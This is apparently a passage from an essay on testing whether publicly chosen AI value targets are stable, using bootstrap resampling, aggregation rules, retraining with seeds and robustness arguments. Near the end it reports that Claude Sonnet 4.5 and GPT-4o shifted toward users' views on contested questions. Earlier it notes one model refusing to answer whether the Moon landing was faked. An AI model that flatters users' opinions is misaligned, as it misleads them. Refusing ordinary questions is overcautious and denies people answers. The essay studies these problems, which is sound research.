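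Much of the disagreement between models may come from inconsistency within each one. Two models disagreed in about 28 per cent of cases, but a single model disagreed with itself in nearly 20 per cent. If every model has a usual reading of a principle and departs from it at random at the same rate, these figures imply that two models' usual readings differ in about 14 per cent of cases. A developer could reduce the random part by running the model several times and taking its most common answer, but this wouldn't remove the differences between models' usual readings.

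With the original principles, the model judge reproduced 64.5 per cent of people's choices, compared with 60.7 per cent for majority vote. Clifford and colleagues explain that a judge can fill gaps in vague principles with its own background preferences, so part of its accuracy may not come from the constitution.

The same issue arises with very general principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an experiment in which the researchers behind Constitutional AI trained a model on a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model was quite well aligned and detected harmfulness better than a model trained with RLHF, so detailed wording may matter less than one would expect. But if a panel unanimously adopts such a principle, most of the model's behaviour has to come from what it learned elsewhere, and two developers who start from different models could end up with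 different assistants.

OpenAI's comparison of its survey with the Model Spec also depends on how a model interprets the Spec. The 80 per cent agreement was between participants and GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that results could change with another model, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the written rules. OpenAI bootstrapped the agreement figures for individual sections of the Spec, but this can't show how another model would have ranked the answers.

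The August publication doesn't report a second panel either. OpenAI had already consulted about 1,000 people in pilot studies, which informed some of the changes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February. Asking both groups the same questions would have provided a partial repeat. In the later CoVal work, Hitzig and colleagues used the crowd's criteria to compare models in the GPT-5 family and found differences in behaviour. Testing the panel's influence would instead require changing the panel while keeping the starting model fixed.

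### Changing the panel and retraining the model

An end-to-end check covers the whole process, from the panel to the assistant's answers. For the persuasion example, it could work as follows:

1. The researcher chooses, say, 200 requests and decides how to classify the answers before she builds any target.
2. She resamples the panel several times or, better, recruits independent panels.
3. Separate teams turn each panel's judgments into principles or training data, following the same written instructions.
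4. She trains copies of the same starting model on each target, using several random seeds. A *seed* is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.
5. She puts the 200 requests to every model, and people who don't know which model produced which answer classify them as declining, setting out several sides or writing the text.

Models trained on the same target with different seeds are an essential control, because they show how much behaviour varies when nothing about the panel has changed. A second control keeps the panel's votes the same but has a different team write the principles. Suppose the average results are these:

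| What differs between two models | Requests they answer the same way |
|---|---|
| Seed | 94% |
| Seed and writing team | 83% |
| Seed, writing team and panel | 81% |

Most of the 19 points of disagreement appear when a new team writes the principles, so the researcher should improve the writing instructions before paying for a larger panel. Without the controls, she might have blamed the panel for all 19 points. She needs several models in each row, because a single pair could be unusually similar or different by chance.

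The assistant could also pass because training hardly affected it. If the starting model already declines every political request, models trained on different panels' judgments may all decline too. The researcher should therefore train one more model on an opposite target, such as writing every text as asked. If that model gives the same answers as the others, their agreement doesn't reflect the panels' judgments.

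Putting the principles in the model's instructions takes much less compute than retraining it. This shows whether different panels' principles lead the model to different answers, but not how training on those principles would change it. A developer who intends to train on them can use prompting to find the panels whose principles seem to change the answers most, and then retrain on those.

Huang and colleagues did retrain models, but they compared the public's constitution with Anthropic's, not the constitutions of two panels. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and raters found them about equally helpful, so such tests can miss large differences between constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also gave a full answer when asked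 whether the Moon landing was faked, while the other model refused.

Both models were trained with the same seeds, data and number of steps, which makes the comparison fairer. But there was only one model per constitution, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary with other seeds. The nine bias results all come from the same pair of models, so they aren't independent confirmations. The experiment provides some evidence that changing the constitution changes behaviour, but no evidence about whether a second public panel would have produced a similar model.

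Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested the effect of who the raters are. Their method, *DemPO*, selects raters by lot to match a population. They started with 1,394 PRISM raters and set quotas based on American adults for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. The researchers drew one panel from a lottery over those that met the quotas. The lottery was designed by an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which maximizes the smallest chance any rater has of being selected, then the second smallest, and so on. Only 56 of the panel's members were based in the United States, so it may not have represented American opinion even though it matched American demographics.

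They trained copies of the same model on different sets of raters and tested them on 3,000 questions, 40 for each of 75 clauses in the constitution from Huang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the models' answers to each one five times. These are the average Borda scores, out of a maximum of 4, for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Score |
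|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No training on preferences | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for two smaller models and under all six aggregation methods, which included Borda, Copeland and Bradley–Terry. These methods combined GPT-5.2's rankings of the finished models, not the raters' preferences, so their agreement shows only that the order doesn't depend on how the researchers combined its rankings. It doesn't show whether a different rule for combining the raters' preferences would have produced a different model, or whether another judge would have preferred the same one.

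The gap between the first and third rows is a reason for caution. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. A model trained on it won't necessarily behave like the average panel's model, but the drawn panel's model scored so much higher that its advantage may not come from representativeness alone. This panel may have been closer to the constitution's values.

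The amount of data is another possible explanation. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training used each pair from the panel about 20 times on average, compared with twice for the full dataset. The two models trained on small datasets took the top two places. The researchers retrained these two for fewer steps, so that they changed as much overall as the other models. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but training still used each of the panel's pairs about 12 times.

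Training on several randomly chosen groups of 145 raters, without quotas, would help separate the effect of representativeness from the effect of a small dataset. Drawing more panels from the same lottery would show how much the result depends on who is selected, and repeating each run with new seeds would show how much of that variation comes from randomness in training. Sana and colleagues report none of these comparisons. They did each training run on a single graphics processor, so repeating the experiment with a handful of panels should be practical.

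## Which checks matter for which kind of value target

A developer who runs all these checks will usually get mixed results, and which results should worry her depends on what she claims about the target. Suppose she adopts the plurality verdict of the panel of 21 and has her assistant decline to write political persuasion. She could defend this target in at least five ways, and a different finding would defeat each one.

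| Claim about the target | What would make "decline" the wrong target |
|---|---|
| It estimates present public opinion | Another option has more support among the public |
| It is the outcome of a fair procedure | The organisers used unfair rules or broke fair ones |
| It is what people would hold after reflection | With time, information and argument, people would choose differently |
| It is the moral truth | Another option is morally better, whatever people think |
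| It consists of terms that most people can accept | Many people have serious objections to it, and fewer object to another option |

"The public chose this" could be a claim about public opinion or about the procedure used to reach the decision. The two are easy to confuse, but disproving one may not disprove the other.

### Matching the checks to the claim

The checks are best suited to an estimate of present opinion. The bootstrap is necessary because it measures sampling error. Some comparison with people who refused the invitation is also necessary, because resampling can't reveal how they differ from those who accepted. Worst-case removal matters little, because a narrow majority that a few removals would reverse may still be an accurate estimate. The aggregation rule matters only if the developer announces a winner. She can report that 38 per cent of the panel rank A first and 52 per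 cent rank it last without choosing a rule. She can also look for evidence outside the panel, since present opinion is a fact about people. A referendum on the same question, or a survey that most people answered, would come close to a ground truth.

If the developer claims only that the procedure was fair, she is relying on what John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called *pure procedural justice*. His example is gambling, where no independent standard determines the right result, and any final distribution of money is fair if the bets were fair and nobody cheated. A criminal trial, by contrast, aims at a result that is correct independently of the trial, and sometimes misses it. If a panel works like gambling, a second panel's different verdict doesn't show that the first was wrong, and bootstrap percentages are irrelevant. Rawls added that people must actually carry out the procedure,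 so the developer can't appeal to a hypothetical vote by a fair panel.

Checking this claim requires an audit of whether everyone had the intended chance of an invitation, whether the organisers fixed the rule before they saw the votes, and whether everyone who voted was eligible. If some voters were ineligible, a removal test shows whether they changed the result. Suppose two of the A-B-C panelists turn out to work for a campaign firm that the rules excluded. Removing them makes C the plurality winner, so the breach changed the result under plurality, but under Borda B wins with or without them.

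An audit can't establish why anyone should follow the result. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, asks what gives any process the right to bind a private company, and how voluntary commitments relate to democratic lawmaking. People would have more reason to follow the result if those who disliked it had accepted the procedure before they knew the outcome, or if a legislature had authorised the procedure.

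A claim about reflective judgment needs more than one panel, because one persuasive member may have swayed a single discussion. The panels should have different facilitators and briefings from opposing teams, and organisers should contact the members again some weeks later to check whether their views have lasted. Resampling the rankings people gave at recruitment doesn't test the claim, since reflection is supposed to change those rankings. The developer also needs evidence that reflection took place. She could test whether panelists understood the facts, can state the strongest argument against their own view, and still endorse the verdict after seeing what the assistant does with it. Someone who changed her ranking because she was tired of arguing would probably fail at least one of these tests.

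Passing a stability check is neither necessary nor sufficient for a verdict to be morally true. In many slave-owning societies, panels of free citizens would probably have endorsed slavery no matter which citizens were chosen or how their votes were counted. A developer who claims moral truth needs moral arguments. She should look for factual mistakes and self-interest behind the panelists' judgments, and check that the principle has no implications she rejects more confidently than she accepts the principle. Stability is relevant to her claim only if the panel's verdict is itself evidence of moral truth, which takes further argument.

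The last claim, that most people can accept the terms, requires a different question. People can accept an option that they would never choose, so a ranking doesn't reveal what they could live with. The ratings from 0 to 10 that the 21 panelists gave earlier come closer, but the result depends on which rating counts as acceptance:

| Lowest acceptable rating | Accept A | Accept B | Accept C |
|---|---|---|---|
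| 4 | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 11 |

Everyone accepts B at a cut-off of 5, but at 6 it has the least acceptance of any option. The organisers should therefore ask directly whether each option is acceptable, and ask those who say no for their reasons. They should also report acceptance by group, since an outvoted minority may not show up in either the total or a removal test. They don't need to know which acceptable option has the most enthusiastic supporters. A second panel is useful mainly for checking whether the same people object for the same reasons.

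### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Scientists often trust a result more when different methods lead to it. The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes the practice in four steps. A researcher examines several independent ways of reaching a result, looks for what stays the same across them, determines the conditions under which it stays the same, and explains any failures. Applied to two panels, the argument from agreement to correctness runs as follows:

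1. One of the options is right, and a panel can either find it or miss it.
2. A panel is more likely to return a particular verdict if that verdict is right than if it is wrong.
3. The panels' errors are independent. Once we know whether the verdict is right, one panel's result gives no further help in predicting the other's.
4. Both panels returned the same verdict.

It follows that the verdict is more likely to be right than it was after one panel.

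Suppose a panel returns a verdict with probability 0.8 when the verdict is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The ratio of these figures, 2, is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the initial odds that the verdict is right by it gives the odds after the panel reports. Even odds therefore become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that the ratios of two pieces of evidence multiply if they are independent in the sense of premise 3. If a second such panel is independent and agrees, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

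Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, uses a more general formula that also covers panels with shared errors:

joint ratio = (S when right / S when wrong) × first panel's ratio × second panel's ratio

*S* is the probability that both panels return the verdict, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. If the second panel always repeats the first, *S* is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25 when the verdict is right and 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 when it is wrong. The joint ratio is then (1.25/2.5) × 2 × 2 = 2, so the second panel adds no evidence.

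| Panels' results | Joint ratio | Probability that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| One panel returns it | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent panels return it | 4 | 80% |
| Three independent panels return it | 8 | 89% |
| Two return it, and the second copies the first half the time | 2.6 | 72% |
| Two return it, and the second always copies the first | 2 | 67% |
| One of two independent panels returns it | 0.67 | 40% |

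These figures assume the verdict starts with a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it started with only a 10 per cent chance, two independent panels would raise that to 31 per cent.

A second panel that agrees can make the verdict less likely to be right. Suppose that when a verdict is wrong, there is a 40 per cent chance that the organisers' briefing misleads every panel into returning it, and otherwise no panel does. When the verdict is right, each panel returns it independently with probability 0.8. After one panel returns the verdict, the probability that it is right is 67 per cent, as before, but after two it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.4), or 62 per cent, and after three it is 56 per cent. Panels that were not misled would sometimes dissent, so a long run of perfect agreement begins to suggest that the briefing produced it. Stegenga and Menon show more generally that evidence from sources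 with different materials and assumptions can support a hypothesis less when combined than separately.

Having different members is therefore not enough to make two panels independent. Two random panels may be independent evidence about what the public thinks, because their sampling errors are unrelated, so a second panel can greatly strengthen a claim about public opinion. But the same panels share most of their errors about what is morally right. If the public is prejudiced against some group, two good samples of it will be prejudiced too, so the second panel may add almost nothing to a claim about moral truth.

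Shared errors can be hard to notice even among experts who disagree. Wimsatt discusses twelve mathematical models of *group selection*, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it benefits a group. Almost all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter in nature. The biologist Michael Wade then found in experiments on flour beetles that group selection could overpower selection among individuals. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all of them. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection but made these assumptions anyway. Briefings from opposing political teams could also share an assumption, for instance that the assistant can reliably tell persuasion from information.

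Panels don't have to differ in everything, however. Stegenga and Menon argue that a shared assumption is harmless if it is well established. Both panels can use the same arithmetic to count votes, for example. A shared briefing that overstates an AI system's accuracy is a more serious problem, because that disputed claim could have produced the agreement. The citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions may have had such a briefing.

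Premise 2 is the hardest to defend for a moral question. To estimate the 0.8 and the 0.4, a researcher would need a set of moral questions with known answers and a record of how often panels got them right. Repeating a panel only measures how often it returns the same verdict. Suppose a panel chooses between two options and is equally accurate whichever is right. If it returns the same verdict in 55 per cent of repeats, that verdict can raise the probability that the chosen option is right from 50 per cent to 55 per cent at most. If it does so in 95 per cent of repeats, the panel is right either 95 per cent of the time or 5 per cent of the time. A more stable verdict is therefore stronger evidence, but a researcher can't tell from the repeats whether it is evidence for or against the chosen option.

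Whether premise 1 holds depends on the claim. It holds for an estimate of opinion, and perhaps for reflective judgment if people's views would settle after enough thought. It fails for pure procedural justice, where no result is right until the procedure produces it. Moral realists accept it for moral truth, and their opponents reject it. If the goal is to find terms that people can accept, several answers may be right, so two panels that choose different ones don't necessarily contradict each other.

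### Agreement between aggregation rules

The argument is weaker when the agreement is between aggregation rules, because a new rule only reprocesses the existing judgments, while a new panel supplies new ones. The nearest parallel in science is agreement between models. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that a result shared by several simplified models is more trustworthy than one from a single model.

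Orzack and Sober (1993) objected to this in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out their argument in three cases: we know that at least one of the models is true, we know that they are all false, or we don't know either way. A shared result is guaranteed to be true only in the first case. In voting, if Borda, instant runoff and plurality all elect B, their agreement guarantees that B is right only if at least one of these rules picks the right option on this profile, and nobody knows whether one does.

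Weisberg accepts the logic, but thinks comparing models can establish something more limited. In his main example, several models of predators and prey imply that a pesticide which kills both will increase the prey relative to the predators. The result still holds when modellers add a limit on the prey population or on how much a predator can eat. They can then conclude that the pesticide will have this effect if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. Whether sharks and cod meet these conditions is an empirical question.

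A similar conditional holds for voting. With three options, an option that leads under both plurality and veto also leads under every positional scoring rule between them, because each option's score is linear in *s*, the value of a second place. In the earlier variant, where three A-B-C panelists rank B first and A second, B has 9 + 12*s* points, A has 5 + 5*s* and C has 7 + 4*s*, so B wins for every *s* from 0 to 1. The developer could then stop arguing about the value of a second place. She would still need evidence that the public's rankings resemble the panel's, and a reason to think that a positional rule suits the decision.

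Philosophers still dispute how far agreement between models resembles agreement between experiments. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns against applying the reasons that support one kind of robustness to another. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that agreement between experiments counts directly as empirical evidence, while agreement between models must first be linked to observations. Dethier thinks the same formula covers both. The dispute makes little practical difference to aggregation rules, because even on Dethier's view, all the rules share any error that comes from bias in the panel's rankings.

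### Arbitrariness without a correct answer

Developers can also value stability for a reason that doesn't assume a right answer. A target that shapes what an assistant does for millions of people shouldn't depend on morally irrelevant accidents, such as who received an invitation or who had flu on the day of the vote. If randomly replacing a few panelists changes the verdict, the target depends on such accidents. Berker and colleagues make a related point about RLHF, in which a limited group of evaluators stands in for society. If an aggregation method gives similar results with other evaluators, the final model depends less on who the evaluators happened to be.

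A result can be fair even if repeating the procedure that produced it would give a different one. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a coin toss is a reasonable way to decide, yet a second toss will pick the other patient half the time. Always picking the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly reproducible but less fair.

The objection succeeds against the simple version of the argument, but a lottery suits some decisions better than others. Suppose the developer picks one of the 21 panelists by lot and adopts her first choice. The assistant then has a 38 per cent chance of declining, a 33 per cent chance of writing the text and a 29 per cent chance of setting out several sides. Two draws give the same verdict only 34 per cent of the time. The procedure treats the panelists equally, because each has the same chance of deciding. But its most likely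 result is declining, which 11 of the 21 rank last, even though B beats both alternatives by wide majorities.

The kidney patients have equal claims and can't share the kidney, so a toss leaves out no reason for choosing one over the other. But the panel's rankings contain reasons to prefer B, and drawing a single panelist discards most of them. A toss also allocates only one kidney, while the value target applies to every user until somebody replaces it.

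A better version of the argument is that chance shouldn't decide a question that relevant reasons could have settled, and that when chance does decide, everyone should have the chance the procedure promised them. Under this principle, a coin toss between A and C after an 11–10 vote would be defensible if B were unavailable, but a toss between A and B would not be.

By the same principle, a test of a lottery should check that the odds stay the same across repeated draws, even though the winner may change. In 10,000 computer draws from the panel of 21, each panelist should be picked about 476 times. An organiser who selects a whole panel by lot can test the draw in the same way, although people with equal odds of an invitation won't have equal odds of a seat if some groups refuse more often. If the organisers recruit through a single website, most of the public has no chance of a seat, so the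 selection is unfair even if the organisers attribute the outcome to luck.

Avoiding arbitrariness isn't enough to justify a target. An assistant that always declined would behave the same no matter who happened to be recruited to the panel, but it would also ignore everyone's values.

### Whether the choice of rule is an accident

A verdict that depends on the aggregation rule sometimes depends on an accident in the same way. An alphabetical tie-break is one such accident. The choice of Borda can be another, since the developer may use it because it was the default in her software, or because she trained an ordinary reward model without knowing that it ranks answers as Borda does.

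But people can give moral reasons for a rule, which they can't do for one panelist's flu. Someone who prefers veto to plurality can argue that sparing people their last choice matters more than giving them their first, and anyone who disagrees with that is disagreeing about values.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the developer would have kept the rule if it had picked a different option. She can show this by publishing her reason before the vote and using the same rule for similar questions. After the vote, she should report which options the other admissible rules would have picked, so that critics can see how much the result depends on her reason. If she finds two rules equally defensible, she could use the more consistent one, since she has no better reason for choosing between them.

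What she claims about the target limits which reasons for choosing a rule are relevant. If she says that most people can accept the target, a rule that counts only first choices is hard to defend because it ignores who objects. If she says that the target summarises present opinion, she may do better to publish the full rankings than to defend any rule.

### Keeping the disagreement in the target

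So far the target has been a single verdict. Frazier describes a growing line of research holding that many contested questions have no single correct set of values to discover or vote on. On this view, an AI system should represent a range of reasonable positions and let people steer it openly between them. The public would still decide which positions to exclude and how to settle conflicts.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes three forms of this idea, taken from a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues. Under *Overton pluralism*, the system's answers cover the range of reasonable views. Under *steerable pluralism*, a user or operator can direct the system towards a chosen set of values. Under *distributional pluralism*, the system gives different answers in the same proportions as the population would. A distributional assistant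 that matched the first choices of the panel of 21 would decline 38 per cent of persuasion requests, set out several sides for 29 per cent and write the text for 33 per cent.

For a distributional target, the researcher should test whether the shares are stable. A simple measure of change is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. Suppose the first panel gives 8 first choices to A, 6 to B and 7 to C, and a second panel gives them 7, 6 and 8. The plurality winner changes from A to C, but the distance is only 1/21, or about 5 percentage points. Conversely, if one panel splits 51–49 and another 90–10 in favour of the same option, the winner is the same but the distance is 39 points.

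With 21 people, the shares in a typical bootstrap panel differ from the original by about 12 points through chance alone, and two new panels would typically differ from each other by about 17. With 2,100 people, these figures fall to about 1.2 and 1.7. A larger panel makes the estimated distribution more precise even when the public is evenly divided and no panel could produce a stable winner.

The other two forms need different tests. For Overton pluralism, the danger is that the panel misses a view. If 2 per cent of the public hold a view, a panel of 21 has only a 35 per cent chance of including any of them, and it takes about 150 people to raise that chance to 95 per cent. For steerable pluralism, each group's values have to be stable separately. If a panel of 1,000 contains 50 members of a religious minority, the margin of error for that group's opinion is about 14 points, compared with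 3 for the whole panel.

Targets of this kind still need some collective verdicts, because somebody has to set the bounds. Suppose the developer includes every view with at least 5 per cent support. If exactly 5 per cent of the public hold a view, about half of all panels of 1,000 will include it, so the decision is as fragile as any close vote. The threshold is also a moral choice, since a cruel view may deserve exclusion however many people hold it.

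A distributional assistant also brings back the lottery problem. Two campaigns that send the same request would get the same treatment only 34 per cent of the time, and one might receive a finished text while its opponent got a refusal. Matching the public's distribution therefore treats users unequally, even though it represents opinions proportionally. Setting out several sides for everyone would avoid this, but it would make a minority's first choice the rule.

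Vishwarupe and colleagues also object that an assistant can match the distribution of users' opinions merely by agreeing with each user. If 60 per cent of users favour a policy and 40 per cent oppose it, an assistant that repeats each user's opinion will produce the correct 60–40 split, but no user will encounter a view other than their own. In a small test, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions and scored poorly on revising their positions for good reasons.

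A researcher can test for this by sending the same request from users who state opposite opinions and comparing the answers each group gets. If the overall distribution of answers is right but each group mostly gets answers that support its own opinion, the disagreement appears across users, but individual conversations show little of it. Judging whether the assistant changed its position for good reasons is harder, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whose reasons count as principled.

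### Responding to combined results

When the target is one verdict, the pattern of failures across the checks suggests what to do next.

| Verdict is fragile to | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling only | The vote is close or the panel is small | Recruit more people, and publish the division if the vote stays close |
| The aggregation rule only | People's rankings are clear, but the rules value them differently | Defend the rule openly and report the other winners |
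| A second panel only | The populations, recruitment or discussions differed | Examine the process, then repeat it or narrow the claim |
| None of these | The verdict is stable under everything the researcher varied | Narrow the claim to those conditions and look for shared bias |

A vote between two options is the typical case of a result that is fragile only to resampling, because all the ordinary voting rules reduce to majority rule. If A and C were the only options, it would take about 1,700 voters, split in the same 11–10 proportion, for the margin of error to be smaller than C's lead over an even split.

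The researcher should deal with fragility to resampling before interpreting a disagreement between panels. If B wins in 99 per cent of resamples of the first panel but the second panel elects A, she should compare the two panels' recruitment lists and briefings. The more checks she runs, the more false alarms she should expect.

When a verdict is sensitive to the aggregation rule as well as to resampling, as plurality's verdict on the panel of 21 is, the developer should choose the rule before recruiting more people. A larger panel can't resolve a disagreement between rules, and the number of people she needs depends on the rule. Here she needs fewer with Borda than with plurality, because Borda's winner already holds in 90 per cent of resamples.

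How she responds to a failed check can depend on what she claims the target is. If the target is present opinion and a second panel in another country disagrees, she can limit the claim to the first country. If the target is moral truth, limiting the claim this way makes little sense unless she can explain why the right answer would differ between the two countries. If she claims only a fair procedure, the original verdict can stand despite a failed bootstrap, as long as the audit finds no breach. She would then have to say that a properly selected panel decided the matter, and stop telling users that the public wants the assistant to decline.

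Sometimes a stable verdict can't be reached. If a large, well-run panel still splits almost evenly and people can't agree on a rule, the developer should publish the rankings, the winner under each rule and the results of any second panel. The assistant must still do something when a user asks for a campaign text, so the developer should also publish the assistant's default behaviour as her own decision, with her reasons and a review date.
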